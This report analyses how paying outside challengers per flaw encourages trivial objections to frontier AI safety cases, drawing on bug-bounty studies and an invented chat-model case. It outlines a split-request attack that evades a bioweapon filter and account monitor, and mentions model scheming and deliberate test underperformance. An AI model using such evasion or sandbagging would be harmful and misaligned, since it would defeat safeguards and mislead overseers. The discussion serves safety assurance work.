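# How paying challengers per flaw rewards trivial objections to AI safety cases

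## Safety cases, paid challengers and the failure in question

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aerospace, nuclear power and the car industry have written them for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) notes that the leading developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, now refer to them in their safety policies too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that a developer should be able to explain why it thinks its system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case is one way to do this.

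The developer usually writes the safety case and also wants to release the product, so there is good reason to have outsiders check the argument. One way to do this is to pay them for each flaw they find. But small flaws are generally much easier to find than serious ones, so someone who earns the same fee for either will tend to file a lot of small ones. The developer's safety staff may spend weeks answering these while a serious flaw waits for their attention. Defeater inflation is this kind of growth in the number of objections without a matching growth in what they reveal about safety.

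### A small safety case and two objections to it

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, divide a safety case into claims (assertions about the system), evidence (facts) and arguments (the reasoning that links them). A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to settle, so the writer breaks it into subclaims until evidence can directly support the lowest ones.

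Here is an invented case for a chat model, with invented numbers.

- **Top claim.** Released as a public chat assistant, the model will not give a person without training in biology serious help towards making a biological weapon.
- **Subclaim A.** A filter blocks dangerous requests before the model answers them. *Evidence:* the developer sent 1,000 dangerous requests, and the filter blocked 990.
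- **Subclaim B.** Anyone who keeps trying loses their account before collecting enough answers to matter. *Evidence:* twenty employees posed as attackers, and a monitor that counts blocked requests closed all twenty accounts within a day.

The top claim depends on both subclaims. The filter lets through one request in a hundred, so a patient attacker would eventually get answers if nobody closed the account. Closing accounts would achieve little if most requests got through.

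A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) writes defeaters as clauses beginning with "unless". For example, a drone's battery charge is sufficient to complete the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. A challenger who sends forbidden requests for a month and keeps the account has rebutted subclaim B. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim rather than the claim itself. If the engineers had tuned the filter on the same 1,000 requests they later tested it with, the filter might still be excellent, but its score of 990 would be weak evidence of that.

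Both kinds appear in the closest thing to a real trial, an outside review of a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Part of the argument was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, rebutted the premise with two incidents that involved no stealth. A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in 2024, and a bad code deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. They also pressed an undercutting defeater that Google DeepMind had acknowledged: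 a model might deliberately do badly on the tests, which would make low scores weak evidence of what it can do.

A challenger is a person or team outside the developer's safety team who is paid to look for defeaters. In this report, an objection is any defeater that a challenger submits, whether or not it proves sound. Two objections to the invented case will come up again.

The minor objection is that twelve of the 1,000 test requests repeat others word for word. The filter blocked all twelve, so removing them lowers its score from the reported 99 per cent to 98.99 per cent (978 out of 988). The objection is sound and the developer should correct the figure, but it shouldn't change anyone's view of the release.

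The deep objection is that every test request asked for something dangerous in a single message. An attacker could split the request into thirty questions, each of the sort a biology student might ask, and put the answers together. The filter would block nothing, and because the monitor counts blocked requests, the account would stay open. Both subclaims lose their support for the attacker who matters, and so does the top claim. The objection counts as undercutting if the challenger files it as reasoning, and as rebutting if the challenger carries out the attack and gets usable instructions.

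For a case to be adequate, Bloomfield and Rushby want a comprehensive search for defeaters, and for each one either an analysis showing that it is harmless or a change to the system or the case. Some doubts may stay if somebody has examined and consciously accepted them, but there must be no credible doubt left "that would change the conclusion". The split-request objection raises such a doubt, unlike the twelve repeats.

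An objection's depth also depends on what else supports the case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters for a case that builds on Google DeepMind's, and notes that many of them would be fatal to an argument based only on the model's inability but matter less when the case relies heavily on oversight and other safeguards. If the developer in the example had also shown that its model knows too little biology to help anyone, the split-request objection would still deserve an answer, but the case could survive it.

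### Four ways for a count to swell

Barrett's team of six spent about four person-months on the review and listed about twenty defeaters, half of which Google DeepMind had already noted. A simple count of these defeaters would give equal weight to the worry that one pass mark was arbitrary and the point that a model might do severe harm without any stealth, by persuading staff to relax their oversight.

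True but trivial points are the most obvious source of inflation. Examples include the twelve repeated requests, missing dates and badly labelled charts. Checking whether objections are true does not filter these out, so the developer has to pay less for them, or nothing.

A challenger can also split one flaw into several objections and be paid for each. Someone who has found the split-request flaw could file it separately against the filter, the filter's test, the monitor and the drill with the twenty employees. This can happen without bad faith. Barrett and colleagues label each defeater by the part of the argument it challenges, so the doubt about deliberate underperformance appears under both the stealth tests and the tests of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), and they note that the underlying issue is the same. Nobody gained from the repetition, but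 a fee per defeater would have paid for it twice. Paying less for trivial objections does not help, because each fragment of a deep objection looks deep. A rule that merges objections with a common cause does help, provided somebody can tell when the cause is common.

Challengers can also overstate the severity of a real flaw. One might title our minor objection "headline safety figure is false", which is accurate in a narrow sense. This raises the count of serious objections even when the total doesn't change. The remedy is to have someone who doesn't profit from the severity rating assign it, which matters more when a scheme pays more for serious flaws than when it pays a flat fee.

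Lastly, some objections are false. A challenger may have misread the case, or may assert that the filter ignores requests in Welsh without having tried one. A language model can produce any number of plausible false objections. A severity scale alone doesn't help, because a challenger can invent a flaw of any severity. The developer needs to require proof up front or penalize challengers whose objections turn out to be wrong. These measures would not remove trivial but true objections, and they might well discourage an honest challenger with a deep objection that is hard to prove.

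### From filing to payment

Under pay per finding, challengers earn a fee for each accepted flaw and nothing for time spent. Software companies do this through bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay anyone who reports a security hole. Audit contests, common for code that handles cryptocurrency, last a few days or weeks. The code's owner puts up a pot of money, many reviewers read the same code at once, and judges divide the pot among the findings they accept. Both kinds of scheme rarely pay a flat fee and usually pay more for worse flaws, so their results are mostly evidence about pay per finding with some severity weighting.

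OpenAI's security bounty on the platform Bugcrowd is a fair example of how a report is handled. Under the rules posted in late 2025, researchers could test only permitted systems and had to keep the details of their reports confidential. Submissions then went through triage, which first sorts them into valid, invalid, duplicate, urgent and minor. OpenAI worked with the researcher to validate the report, and promised credit only to the first person to report a unique vulnerability that led to a change in code or configuration. Most findings received an initial priority from Bugcrowd's standard rating scale. OpenAI could change the priority and the reward at its sole discretion, based on likelihood or impact, but had to give the researcher a detailed explanation if it downgraded an issue. Findings given the lowest grade, "informational", earned nothing. Higher grades usually earned between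 $200 and $6,500, with a maximum of $20,000.

OpenAI has since substantially raised its maximum payout for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (Centrum.cz, 2026) describes two of the hypothetical cases OpenAI published to explain the new scale. A flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with one click would earn $51,577, and one that exposes other people's conversations would earn $171,925.

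This route has a check for each kind of inflation: validation for false reports, the rule on duplicates for some of the splitting, the company's own rating for overstated severity, and the unpaid bottom grade for trivia. But each check takes someone's time before they know whether the report deserved it.

### What exists for AI, and how far software evidence carries

No developer appears to have paid challengers per defeater against a safety case for a frontier model, though outsiders have reviewed safety arguments. Besides their own work, Barrett and colleagues cite METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. But they mention no fee per defeater in their account of the method, and a review by one appointed team is very different from paying anyone who submits a valid objection.

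AI companies that pay outsiders by results pay them for finding misbehaviour by a model or product. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for abuse risks that fall short of a security hole, such as hidden text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent. SecurityWeek reported a top reward of $7,500. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes comparable offers from Anthropic and Google, and reports that OpenAI's programme had rewarded six vulnerabilities, with a recent average payout of $250. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes $300,000 in prizes for tactics that break the safeguards of leading models. An older proposal, Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, presents such schemes as a backup to audits and other expert testing.

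A private programme from OpenAI (2026) comes closest to paying for a deep objection. It offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the model's safeguards that defeats a predefined biosafety challenge. A successful jailbreak would damage any safety case that relied on those safeguards. However, OpenAI fixed the test in advance, so the judges do not have to decide what counts as a flaw, and someone who thinks the challenge uses the wrong questions cannot submit that objection.

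The evidence on paying challengers therefore comes from software security. One difference between a software bug and a flaw in an argument is that a bug can usually be reproduced. For agent-hijacking attacks, OpenAI requires the behaviour to recur at least half the time, which a triager can check by running the attack. An objection that rebuts a claim with a demonstration may pass a similar test, but an undercutting objection often cannot, because it disputes how much a piece of evidence proves. Barrett and colleagues tried to weigh Google DeepMind's test results by asking how much more likely each would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Even with two members of the same team doing the grading and no money depending on the result, they settled for verbal grades such as "weak confirmation", partly because numbers would have been highly subjective.

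The repair also differs. A programmer can usually patch one bug without changing the rest of the program, and bounty rules assume this. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety programme rewards "bug fixes" and cannot reward requests for general improvements. The company's older security rules excluded model safety issues altogether as "not individual, discrete bugs". A deep objection may invalidate the whole safety case. To answer the split-request objection, the developer would need a filter that reads whole conversations, a monitor that watches for something other than blocked requests, new tests of both, and probably a later release date. The bounty's rule of thumb that a finding counts if it leads to a change would also mislead here, because the twelve repeated requests lead to an immediate correction, while the deep objection may lead to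 months of argument.

The record of software bug bounties is fair evidence of how people behave when each report might earn a fee, including how many duplicates and false reports they send. It is weaker evidence of whether anyone can grade objections to a safety case consistently. It probably also overstates how honestly developers would grade those objections, because a deep objection is a reason for a developer to delay its own product.

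There are four main positions on what to do. One is to keep the fee per flaw but weight it by severity, so that a deep objection pays many times what a minor one does. Another is to cap how many objections a challenger may file and screen them before they reach the safety team. A third is to pay for the search itself, including a null result, which is a documented search that found no flaw worth reporting. The last is to remove the payment, as the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source data transfer tool, did with their bug bounty.

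## Why a fee per flaw favours small objections

A developer that pays per finding doesn't need to know how many hours a challenger worked, because an unsuccessful search earns nothing. This is an advantage because it is hard to observe how much thought someone has given to an argument. A consultant on a day rate might spend a week working out how an attacker would get round the filter in the invented case, or might skim the document and write "no serious concerns", and the developer would struggle to tell which had happened.

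The offer also reaches people whom the developer would never have thought of hiring. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) notes that in-house teams and hired testers are limited in number and range of expertise, while a public product faces attackers of every sort. Volunteers may not supply the same variety for free. The encryption library OpenSSL had a serious security flaw for two years while anyone could read its code, and Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* concludes that it takes a lot of money to get enough people to look.

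Bounties have also been fairly cheap. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that over three years Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties for flaws in its Chrome browser, and Mozilla about $570,000 on 190 for Firefox. These bounties accounted for 28 per cent of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24 per cent of those in Firefox's. Each programme cost less than $200,000 a year, which compared well with hiring full-time security researchers. Mozilla paid a fixed amount per flaw, so something close to a flat fee can produce a lot of useful work.

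Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, cite a later estimate that the average public programme costs $85,000 a year, less than the cost of two British software engineers, and finds 156 distinct vulnerabilities. But it leaves out the staff time companies spend sifting reports, which is the cost that matters most if the worry is a flood of small objections.

A defender of the flat fee could add that minor objections are worth having because they are usually easy to fix and occasionally reveal a larger problem. Suppose the developer investigated the twelve repeated requests and found that a script had produced all 1,000 requests from forty templates. The filter's score would then cover forty kinds of request instead of a thousand, a much more serious flaw than a wrong decimal.

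It is unclear how often this happens. The security researcher Katie Moussouris has argued that bugs are signs of larger flaws in a company's processes, and that only large companies have the resources to diagnose them. Sridhar and Ng reasoned that if she was right, large companies should receive fewer reports, other things being equal, because each bug would lead them to prevent others. They found that larger companies received very slightly more. This test is rather indirect, because large companies may also have more complicated systems to attack. In any case, somebody has to trace the small flaw to the large one, and a fee for the small flaw doesn't pay for that work.

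### What an hour of searching earns

A challenger who wants to earn money will compare what different kinds of work pay:

expected pay per hour = chance of acceptance × fee ÷ hours spent

Suppose the developer pays a flat $500 for each accepted objection. The hours and chances in this table are illustrative guesses. A careless objection is one the challenger files after a quick skim, without checking it.

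| Objection | Hours | Chance of acceptance | Expected pay per hour | Number filed in 80 hours | Expected income from 80 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 2 | 80% | $200 | 40 | $16,000 |
| Careless | 0.25 | 5% | $100 | 320 | $8,000 |
| Deep | 80 | 25% | $1.56 | 1 | $125 |

The deep objection has a low chance of success because most searches for a fatal flaw fail and the developer may dispute what the challenger does find. To match the $200 an hour from minor objections, its fee would have to be $64,000, or 128 times the minor fee. The longer search accounts for a factor of 40, and the lower chance of success accounts for the remaining factor of 3.2. The developer could instead close the gap by cutting the minor fee to $3.91, but then all the work would pay $1.56 an hour or less and nobody would do it for the money.

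The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact guesses. With a flat fee of $500, an objection that takes more than two and a half hours earns less than $200 an hour, even if the developer is certain to accept it. A challenger might need only a minute to think of splitting a dangerous request into thirty innocent questions, but showing that this works would take far longer than an afternoon, because the challenger has to write the questions, collect the answers and establish that an untrained person could use them.

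If minor objections ran out, challengers in this example would turn to careless objections before deep ones, because careless objections pay 64 times as much per hour as the deep search and never run out. A plain fee per flaw has no severity weights, which would change these ratios, and no deposit that challengers lose on rejection, which could make careless filing unprofitable.

Splitting objections into separate filings widens the gap. A challenger could file each of the twelve repeated requests as its own objection. If the eleven extra filings take an hour in total, the three hours of work have an expected return of $4,800, or $1,600 an hour. A challenger could also file the split-request objection four times, once for each part of the case it undermines, which raises its return from $1.56 to about $6.25 an hour. The return on the minor objection grows eightfold and the return on the deep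 one only fourfold, because minor flaws tend to come in lists while a deep objection usually rests on a single idea.

Deep searches also carry a greater risk of earning nothing in a given month. Somebody who works 160 hours a month has time for two deep searches, and the chance that both fail is 56 per cent. At a fee of $64,000, either kind of work would bring in an average of $32,000 a month, but the standard deviation would be about $39,000 for deep searches and $1,800 for minor objections. A challenger with rent to pay would want much more than $64,000, or a salary, before switching to deep searches.

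Another challenger may also file the same objection first, and Sridhar and Ng note that the slower one then earns nothing. Suppose each hour of work carries a 1 per cent chance of this happening. A two-hour search would finish first 98 per cent of the time and an eighty-hour search only 45 per cent, so the fee for a deep flaw would have to rise to about $140,000 to compete. One per cent is probably too high for deep flaws, since fewer people look for them. But a challenger who is beaten to a deep flaw loses two weeks of work, compared with two hours for a minor one.

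Slow repairs add to this risk. A developer may need months to answer a deep objection to a safety case, and anyone else who finds the same objection in the meantime earns nothing.

Racing also affects what challengers write. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (O'Hare and Shepherd, 2020) describes hunters who hurry to submit and leave out essential details. The company then has to ask for them, and if someone else meanwhile submits a full report of the same flaw, that report counts as a duplicate. A sensible challenger to a safety case would file the split-request idea as a paragraph of reasoning on the first day and leave the experiment to the developer.

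### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) analyses the general version of this problem. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents replied that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and good writing and speech.

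In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, some of which the payer can measure better than others. In the two-task case considered here, the payer can measure only one. The worker receives a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured output. How much the worker dislikes the effort depends only on the total, so an hour spent on one task makes the next hour on the other more unpleasant. For a safety case, the measured task is producing objections that the developer will accept, and the unmeasured task is searching for the flaw that would overturn the main conclusion.

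A worker who puts each hour where it earns most will spend all their time on the measured task if its output is paid at any rate above zero, because an extra hour on the unmeasured task earns nothing. A payer who needs both tasks done therefore has to pay a fixed wage, with nothing extra for measured output. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for jobs that are worthless if the unmeasured part gets no attention, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. They use the result to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can check the date but can't easily measure the builder's attention to detail.

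The model assumes that people are happy to work up to some limit without extra pay, and that they will divide this time between tasks however the payer asks. They would therefore work under a fixed wage even if nobody could check the work. Pay for output can get them to work past the limit, but it also determines which task they work on.

This is the extreme case, in which the two tasks compete for every hour. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for tasks that compete less, or that help each other. If the worker is indifferent to risk, it comes down to

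best rate = *M* − *d* × *U*

where *M* is the value to the payer of one more unit of measured work, *U* is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and *d* is the amount of unmeasured work that the extra measured unit displaces. Say that correcting a minor flaw is worth $500 to the developer, and that hunting for it displaces deep searching worth $450. The best fee is then $50. If the hunt displaces more than $500 worth, the developer shouldn't pay for minor flaws at all. If minor work makes deep work easier, *d* is negative and the fee should be higher than $500. Risk aversion together with errors in measurement pulls the rate closer to zero.

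Looking for small flaws probably helps a challenger find large ones at first. A challenger has to read the case closely to find the split-request flaw, and checking the test requests one by one is a decent way to do that. But by the fortieth mislabelled chart, the challenger is no longer learning anything about the argument. This suggests that a challenger's first few minor objections are worth more to the developer than the rest, although a flat fee is the same for all of them.

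### Where the model fits badly

The model above has one worker, but a bounty has many, and the effort an objection takes varies widely among them. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes professionals, for whom security research is a major source of income, from incidental researchers, who come across a bug while using a product for something else. An incidental researcher needs only enough money to make writing the report worthwhile. Likewise, a biosecurity expert who has spent years thinking about how people piece together dangerous knowledge might need three hours for the split-request objection instead of eighty. A flat fee can therefore bring in deep objections that somebody more or less has already, but it gives people very little reason to look for new ones.

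Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a payer with several workers does best to put the easily measured tasks into one job and the others into a second, and to tie pay strongly to output only in the first. A developer could apply this by offering a bounty for errors in figures and references while a separate team on fixed pay looks for deep flaws.

Challengers who care about safety fit the model less well. In the fixed-wage argument, the worker has no preference between the tasks, so even the smallest fee decides which one they choose. Someone worried about AI-assisted bioweapons does have a preference, and may well be willing to do the eighty-hour search unpaid and see $500 as a bonus.

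Reputation can work in the same direction. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that an independent contractor who owns a valuable asset will look after it without being told to, so the payer can safely offer strong rewards for output as well. A challenger's reputation could be such an asset if it is built on deep findings. Bounty platforms only partly meet this condition. According to O'Hare and Shepherd, some award reputation points for successful submissions and display them on leaderboards, and the points often determine who may enter private programmes. A hunter can collect points by reporting many small flaws. Confidentiality rules such as OpenAI's also make it hard to become known for one brilliant report.

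Sridhar and Ng analysed HackerOne, the largest bounty platform, using programmes that had received over 50,000 valid reports between 2014 and 2020. They estimated that a 10 per cent increase in bounties brings in only 1 to 2 per cent more valid reports, and concluded that hunters' motives are largely non-monetary. Taken alone, this result would mean that the pay-per-hour calculation predicts rather little. But they think their estimate is probably too low, because they had no measure of severity. HackerOne's programme managers also told them that newcomers care least about how much a bounty pays, while the best hunters, who have other offers, care more.

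Wang and colleagues looked at serious flaws separately. In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for bugs in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the reward for the lowest tier unchanged. Over the next six months, researchers found three more top-tier bugs a month than before. Many were found by researchers who had taken part before the change, which suggests that they could have found such bugs earlier but hadn't thought it worth the effort. Two other Google programmes, whose rewards had not changed, saw no significant increase. The numbers are small, and Wang and colleagues warn that something else may have changed at the same time. Still, people who can find serious flaws do seem to respond to how much they are paid for them relative to other flaws, which is most of what the argument against a flat fee requires.

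A higher fee may motivate challengers to a safety case less than it motivates bug bounty hunters. Wang and colleagues cite experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, in which bonuses improved the work only if workers believed that more effort would lead to better results. A bounty hunter can expect a large program to contain some undiscovered bug, but someone who studies a safety case for eighty hours doesn't know whether it contains a deep flaw.

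### Why hunters move on instead of digging deeper

The pay-per-hour calculation treats each search as a separate choice, but in practice a hunter who has found one flaw has to decide whether to stay and look for another. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart and colleagues, 2016) studied this choice with data from 35 public programmes on HackerOne up to February 2016.

They found that the chance of making a *k*-th find in the same programme falls in proportion to *k* to the power of −1.85, while the reward rises in proportion to *k* to the power of 1.40. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it falls in proportion to *k* to the power of −0.45. A tenth find is about 1.4 per cent as likely as a first and pays about 25 times as much, so its expected payoff is about 35 per cent of the first's. It would have to pay about 71 times as much as the first for the expected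 payoff to stay level.

Maillart and colleagues liken the hunter's position to the St Petersburg paradox, a coin-tossing game in which the prizes keep growing as the outcomes that win them become less likely. The game has an infinite expected value, yet most people would pay very little to play it. Hunters face a worse gamble, because their prizes don't grow fast enough to make up for the falling chance of winning them.

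Discovery across a whole programme also slows down, with the rate proportional to the time since launch raised to the power of −0.4. Ten weeks after launch, the rate is about 40 per cent of what it was after one week. Hunters leave for other companies' new programmes, where nobody has yet found the easy flaws. Staying has the advantage that they already know the code, but that is apparently not enough to keep most of them.

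These figures cover finds and rewards but not hours, so they don't directly show what a hunter earns by digging deeper. The fall in *k* also may not reflect growing difficulty. Finifter and colleagues found that the typical recipient of a Chrome or Firefox bounty had received only one, and many of these people may never have intended to look for a second. If most participants don't intend to keep looking, tenth finds will be rare even when a determined hunter could make them quite easily. The decline over time is better supported. Sridhar and Ng, who studied a larger set of programmes, found that a programme at the 75th percentile of age receives 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th. The median programme receives four.

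Maillart's team found that new programmes reduce the number of reports to existing ones. Sridhar and Ng object that cause and effect may run the other way, since companies might sign up because existing programmes are doing well. To remove this bias, they used publicly reported data breaches to predict when companies join, and found no statistically significant effect of new programmes. Their estimates are still negative, and larger in size than the one from a simple regression on their own data, but the margin of error is now too wide to rule out zero. It is therefore plausible but unproven that hunters move to new programmes, and the effect may be weaker in private programmes, which have a more stable group of participants.

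If challengers to safety cases behave in the same way, each new model will draw them away from older cases. It would come with a new or revised safety case, full of new figures to check, and a challenger could collect the easy fees there instead of working on the old case for another two weeks. O'Hare and Shepherd mention that an existing programme can imitate a launch by opening its systems to hunters in stages. This would work poorly for a safety case, because a challenger who saw only the filter one month and only the monitor the next could easily miss that the same thirty questions get past both.

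They also warn that incomplete searching may give a company a false sense of security. When objections to its safety case dwindle after the first few weeks, the company may conclude that the argument has held up. But objections would also dwindle if the challengers had submitted the minor ones and moved on to another company's case.

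## What a flood of objections does to the developer's answer

Suppose the developer of the invented chat model has 100 staff hours to deal with objections before the planned release. Challengers file 60 minor objections, each of which takes an hour and a half to check, correct and answer. One challenger also files the split-request objection, which takes 40 hours to investigate. The staff have to write the thirty questions, put them to the model, get a biologist to judge the answers and work out which parts of the safety case still hold. Any repair would take additional time.

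Answering all the objections would take 130 hours. If the staff answer them in order of arrival and the deep one comes last, the minor ones take 90 hours and leave 10 for it. Those 10 hours might be enough to write the questions and confirm that the filter lets them through, but not to find out whether an untrained person could use the answers.

If the deep objection arrived at a random point in the queue, it would get its full 40 hours about two times in three, because the staff could answer up to 40 minor objections first and still have enough time. But a flat fee makes a late arrival likely. In the earlier example, a minor objection took a challenger two hours and the deep one took 80, so most of the minor objections would be filed before anyone had finished a deep search. Racing helps a little, since a challenger who files the bare idea on the first day gets a place near the front.

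Another 30 staff hours would solve the problem as stated, but a single challenger can produce twenty more minor objections in 40 hours, and those take the staff another 30 hours to answer. Careless objections use up staff time even faster. If one takes 15 minutes to file and 30 minutes to reject, each hour a challenger spends filing them takes two hours of staff time.

Now suppose a manager tracks progress by the share of objections closed. The table compares three ways of spending the 100 hours.

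| How the staff spend 100 hours | Minor objections closed | Hours on the deep objection | Share closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of arrival, deep objection last and left open | 60 | 10 | 60 of 61 (98%) |
| Deep objection first | 40 | 40 | 41 of 61 (67%) |
| Order of arrival, deep objection closed with a superficial reply | 60 | 10 | 61 of 61 (100%) |

The staff get their worst score if they investigate the deep objection properly, and a perfect score if they instead spend the last ten hours writing that the monitor would probably notice such an attacker and mark the objection as closed.

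A target like this also affects which objections the staff answer first. Suppose the same load arrives before each of four releases, and the staff always start with whatever they can close fastest. That leaves 10 hours per release for the deep objections, so after four releases the staff have finished one and three are still waiting. They have nevertheless closed 241 of 244 objections, or 99 per cent. If they had answered objections in order of arrival, the first deep one would at least have been at the head of the queue for the second release.

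### How maintainers describe the burden

There seem to be no published figures on how safety staff divide their time between objections to a safety case. The nearest evidence comes from maintainers of open-source software, who have to deal with security reports, often in their spare time.

In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review*, Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) studied maintainers who had dealt with bounty reports. Most had used huntr, a platform that paid people for finding flaws in open-source projects, so the maintainers received the reports without funding the bounties. First, 51 maintainers listed the benefits and challenges of reviewing such reports. Then 90 maintainers, most new to the study, rated how important each one was. Seventeen from the first group also gave interviews.

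Low-quality or spam reports were the most common complaint, with 22 of the 51 maintainers listing them, but they came fifth out of twelve challenges in the ratings. The top-rated challenge was that hunters focus on money or CVEs rather than securing the software. CVEs are entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and some hunters collect them to build a reputation. Pressure to review reports quickly came second, difficulty in testing fixes third and overstated severity fourth.

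The differences are not very large. Ayala and colleagues converted the ratings into scores that add up to 1, so each challenge would score 0.083 if maintainers minded them all equally. Hunters' focus on money or CVEs scored 0.141 and low-quality reports 0.094. In the model behind these scores, the chance that a maintainer ranks one challenge above another is its score divided by the sum of the two:

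0.141 ÷ (0.141 + 0.094) = 60%

So the model implies that about two maintainers in five would put low-quality reports above hunters' motives.

This only partly supports the staff-hours example. The time that reviewing takes and the number of duplicates ranked ninth and eleventh, which suggests that volume isn't the main problem. Maintainers seem to mind the hunters' motives and pushiness more. But ten of the seventeen interviewees blamed the mass of poor reports on hunters' pursuit of money and CVEs. Eleven had received reports with overstated severity, and one described hunters who "just check off all the maximums" to see whether they could get away with it. Another had fixed the flaw in a low-quality report and felt that this hardly improved the software, which is roughly the effect of answering a minor objection.

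Ayala's team didn't measure hours or check whether serious reports had to wait. They warn that maintainers who feel overwhelmed may overlook critical vulnerabilities, but they infer this from the answers. The sample probably leaves out some of the worst experiences, because the maintainers in the first survey and the interviews had all received at least one valid report through huntr. Many maintainers were glad of the scheme, and 33 of the 51 listed better security as a benefit. All 17 interviewees wanted to find time for reports of real vulnerabilities.

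A second study, *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2024), offers a comparison because it covered handling vulnerabilities in general rather than bounties. It surveyed 80 maintainers whose projects had a known history of vulnerabilities and interviewed 22 of them. The most common general challenge was trusting the other software a project depends on (36 maintainers), followed by lack of understanding (35), time (25) and resources (23). Poor reports from hunters were not a category. Twenty-four maintainers complained about noise, but they meant false alarms from automated tools.

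This suggests that poor reports are a bigger burden where somebody pays for each flaw. I don't put much weight on it, because the two studies asked different people different questions.

A developer's safety staff would probably cope better than these maintainers with the same number of objections. They are paid for the work and know the subject, whereas half the interviewees in the second study ran their projects alone, and most maintainers in both studies had no background in security. But safety staff often can't dismiss a false objection by trying to reproduce it. Both studies date from 2024, so they don't cover the later load that led curl's maintainers to end their bounty.

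### Eliminative argumentation and the count of defeaters

Eliminative argumentation offers a more respectable reason than a management target for closing many objections. In this approach, confidence in a claim grows as people identify reasons to doubt it and then eliminate them. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) took the idea from Francis Bacon and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen and applied it to safety arguments. On this view, a successful test adds to confidence only if it removes a particular doubt.

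The software company BlackBerry QNX has adopted the method, originally called eliminative induction. Its *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* gives a practical reason. People tend to find evidence for whatever they set out to show, so the company asks its engineers to argue that the system is unsafe and to record every doubt they have.

Goodenough and his co-authors use two other kinds of defeater besides rebutting ones. Undermining defeaters attack the evidence, and undercutting defeaters attack the step from the evidence to the claim. In the invented case, the objection about the twelve repeated requests is undermining, because the test had fewer distinct requests than the developer reported. The split-request objection, filed as reasoning, is still undercutting in this narrower sense, because it challenges the conclusion drawn from the filter's score, not the score itself.

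*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) expresses confidence in a claim as "*i* out of *n*", where *n* is the number of defeaters, or specific doubts, that people have identified and *i* is the number they have eliminated. One example concerns the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no mistakes by users. The paper identifies six defeaters, such as the possibility that the reviewers looked at an old design or that there were too few trials to expose a problem. The case eliminates four of them, but it doesn't rule out that the people in the trials were untypical users or that they used the device in untypical conditions. Confidence in the claim is therefore 4 out of 6.

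The 2012 report explains that this figure is not a fraction, so it shouldn't be read as 67 per cent. For example, 2 out of 4 can't be reduced to 1 out of 2, because that would hide one of the two doubts still open. The figure also has little to do with the probability that the claim is true. The 2013 paper calls the denominator "not so interesting". The main concern is residual doubt, meaning the defeaters that nobody has eliminated, because someone can then decide whether these are important enough to deserve more work. Goodenough's later slides, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015), describe confidence as "absence of doubt".

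These warnings matter a lot once challengers earn a fee per flaw. Suppose a safety case has ten known defeaters and the developer has eliminated eight. Two serious ones remain open, the split-request objection and a doubt about whether the monitor can catch an attacker who uses several accounts. Challengers then file 90 trivial defeaters, and the developer answers them all.

| | Identified | Eliminated | Count as a percentage | Serious defeaters open |
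| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 10 | 8 | 80% | 2 |
| After | 100 | 98 | 98% | 2 |

Nobody has learned anything about either of the serious defeaters, yet an executive who sees only the percentage will think the case has become much stronger. At $500 each, the 90 trivial objections cost the developer $45,000 in fees, plus 135 staff hours. That could be cheap for a company that wants to release its product and show an impressive figure. The challengers welcome the fees, and all of this can happen without either side intending to deceive anyone.

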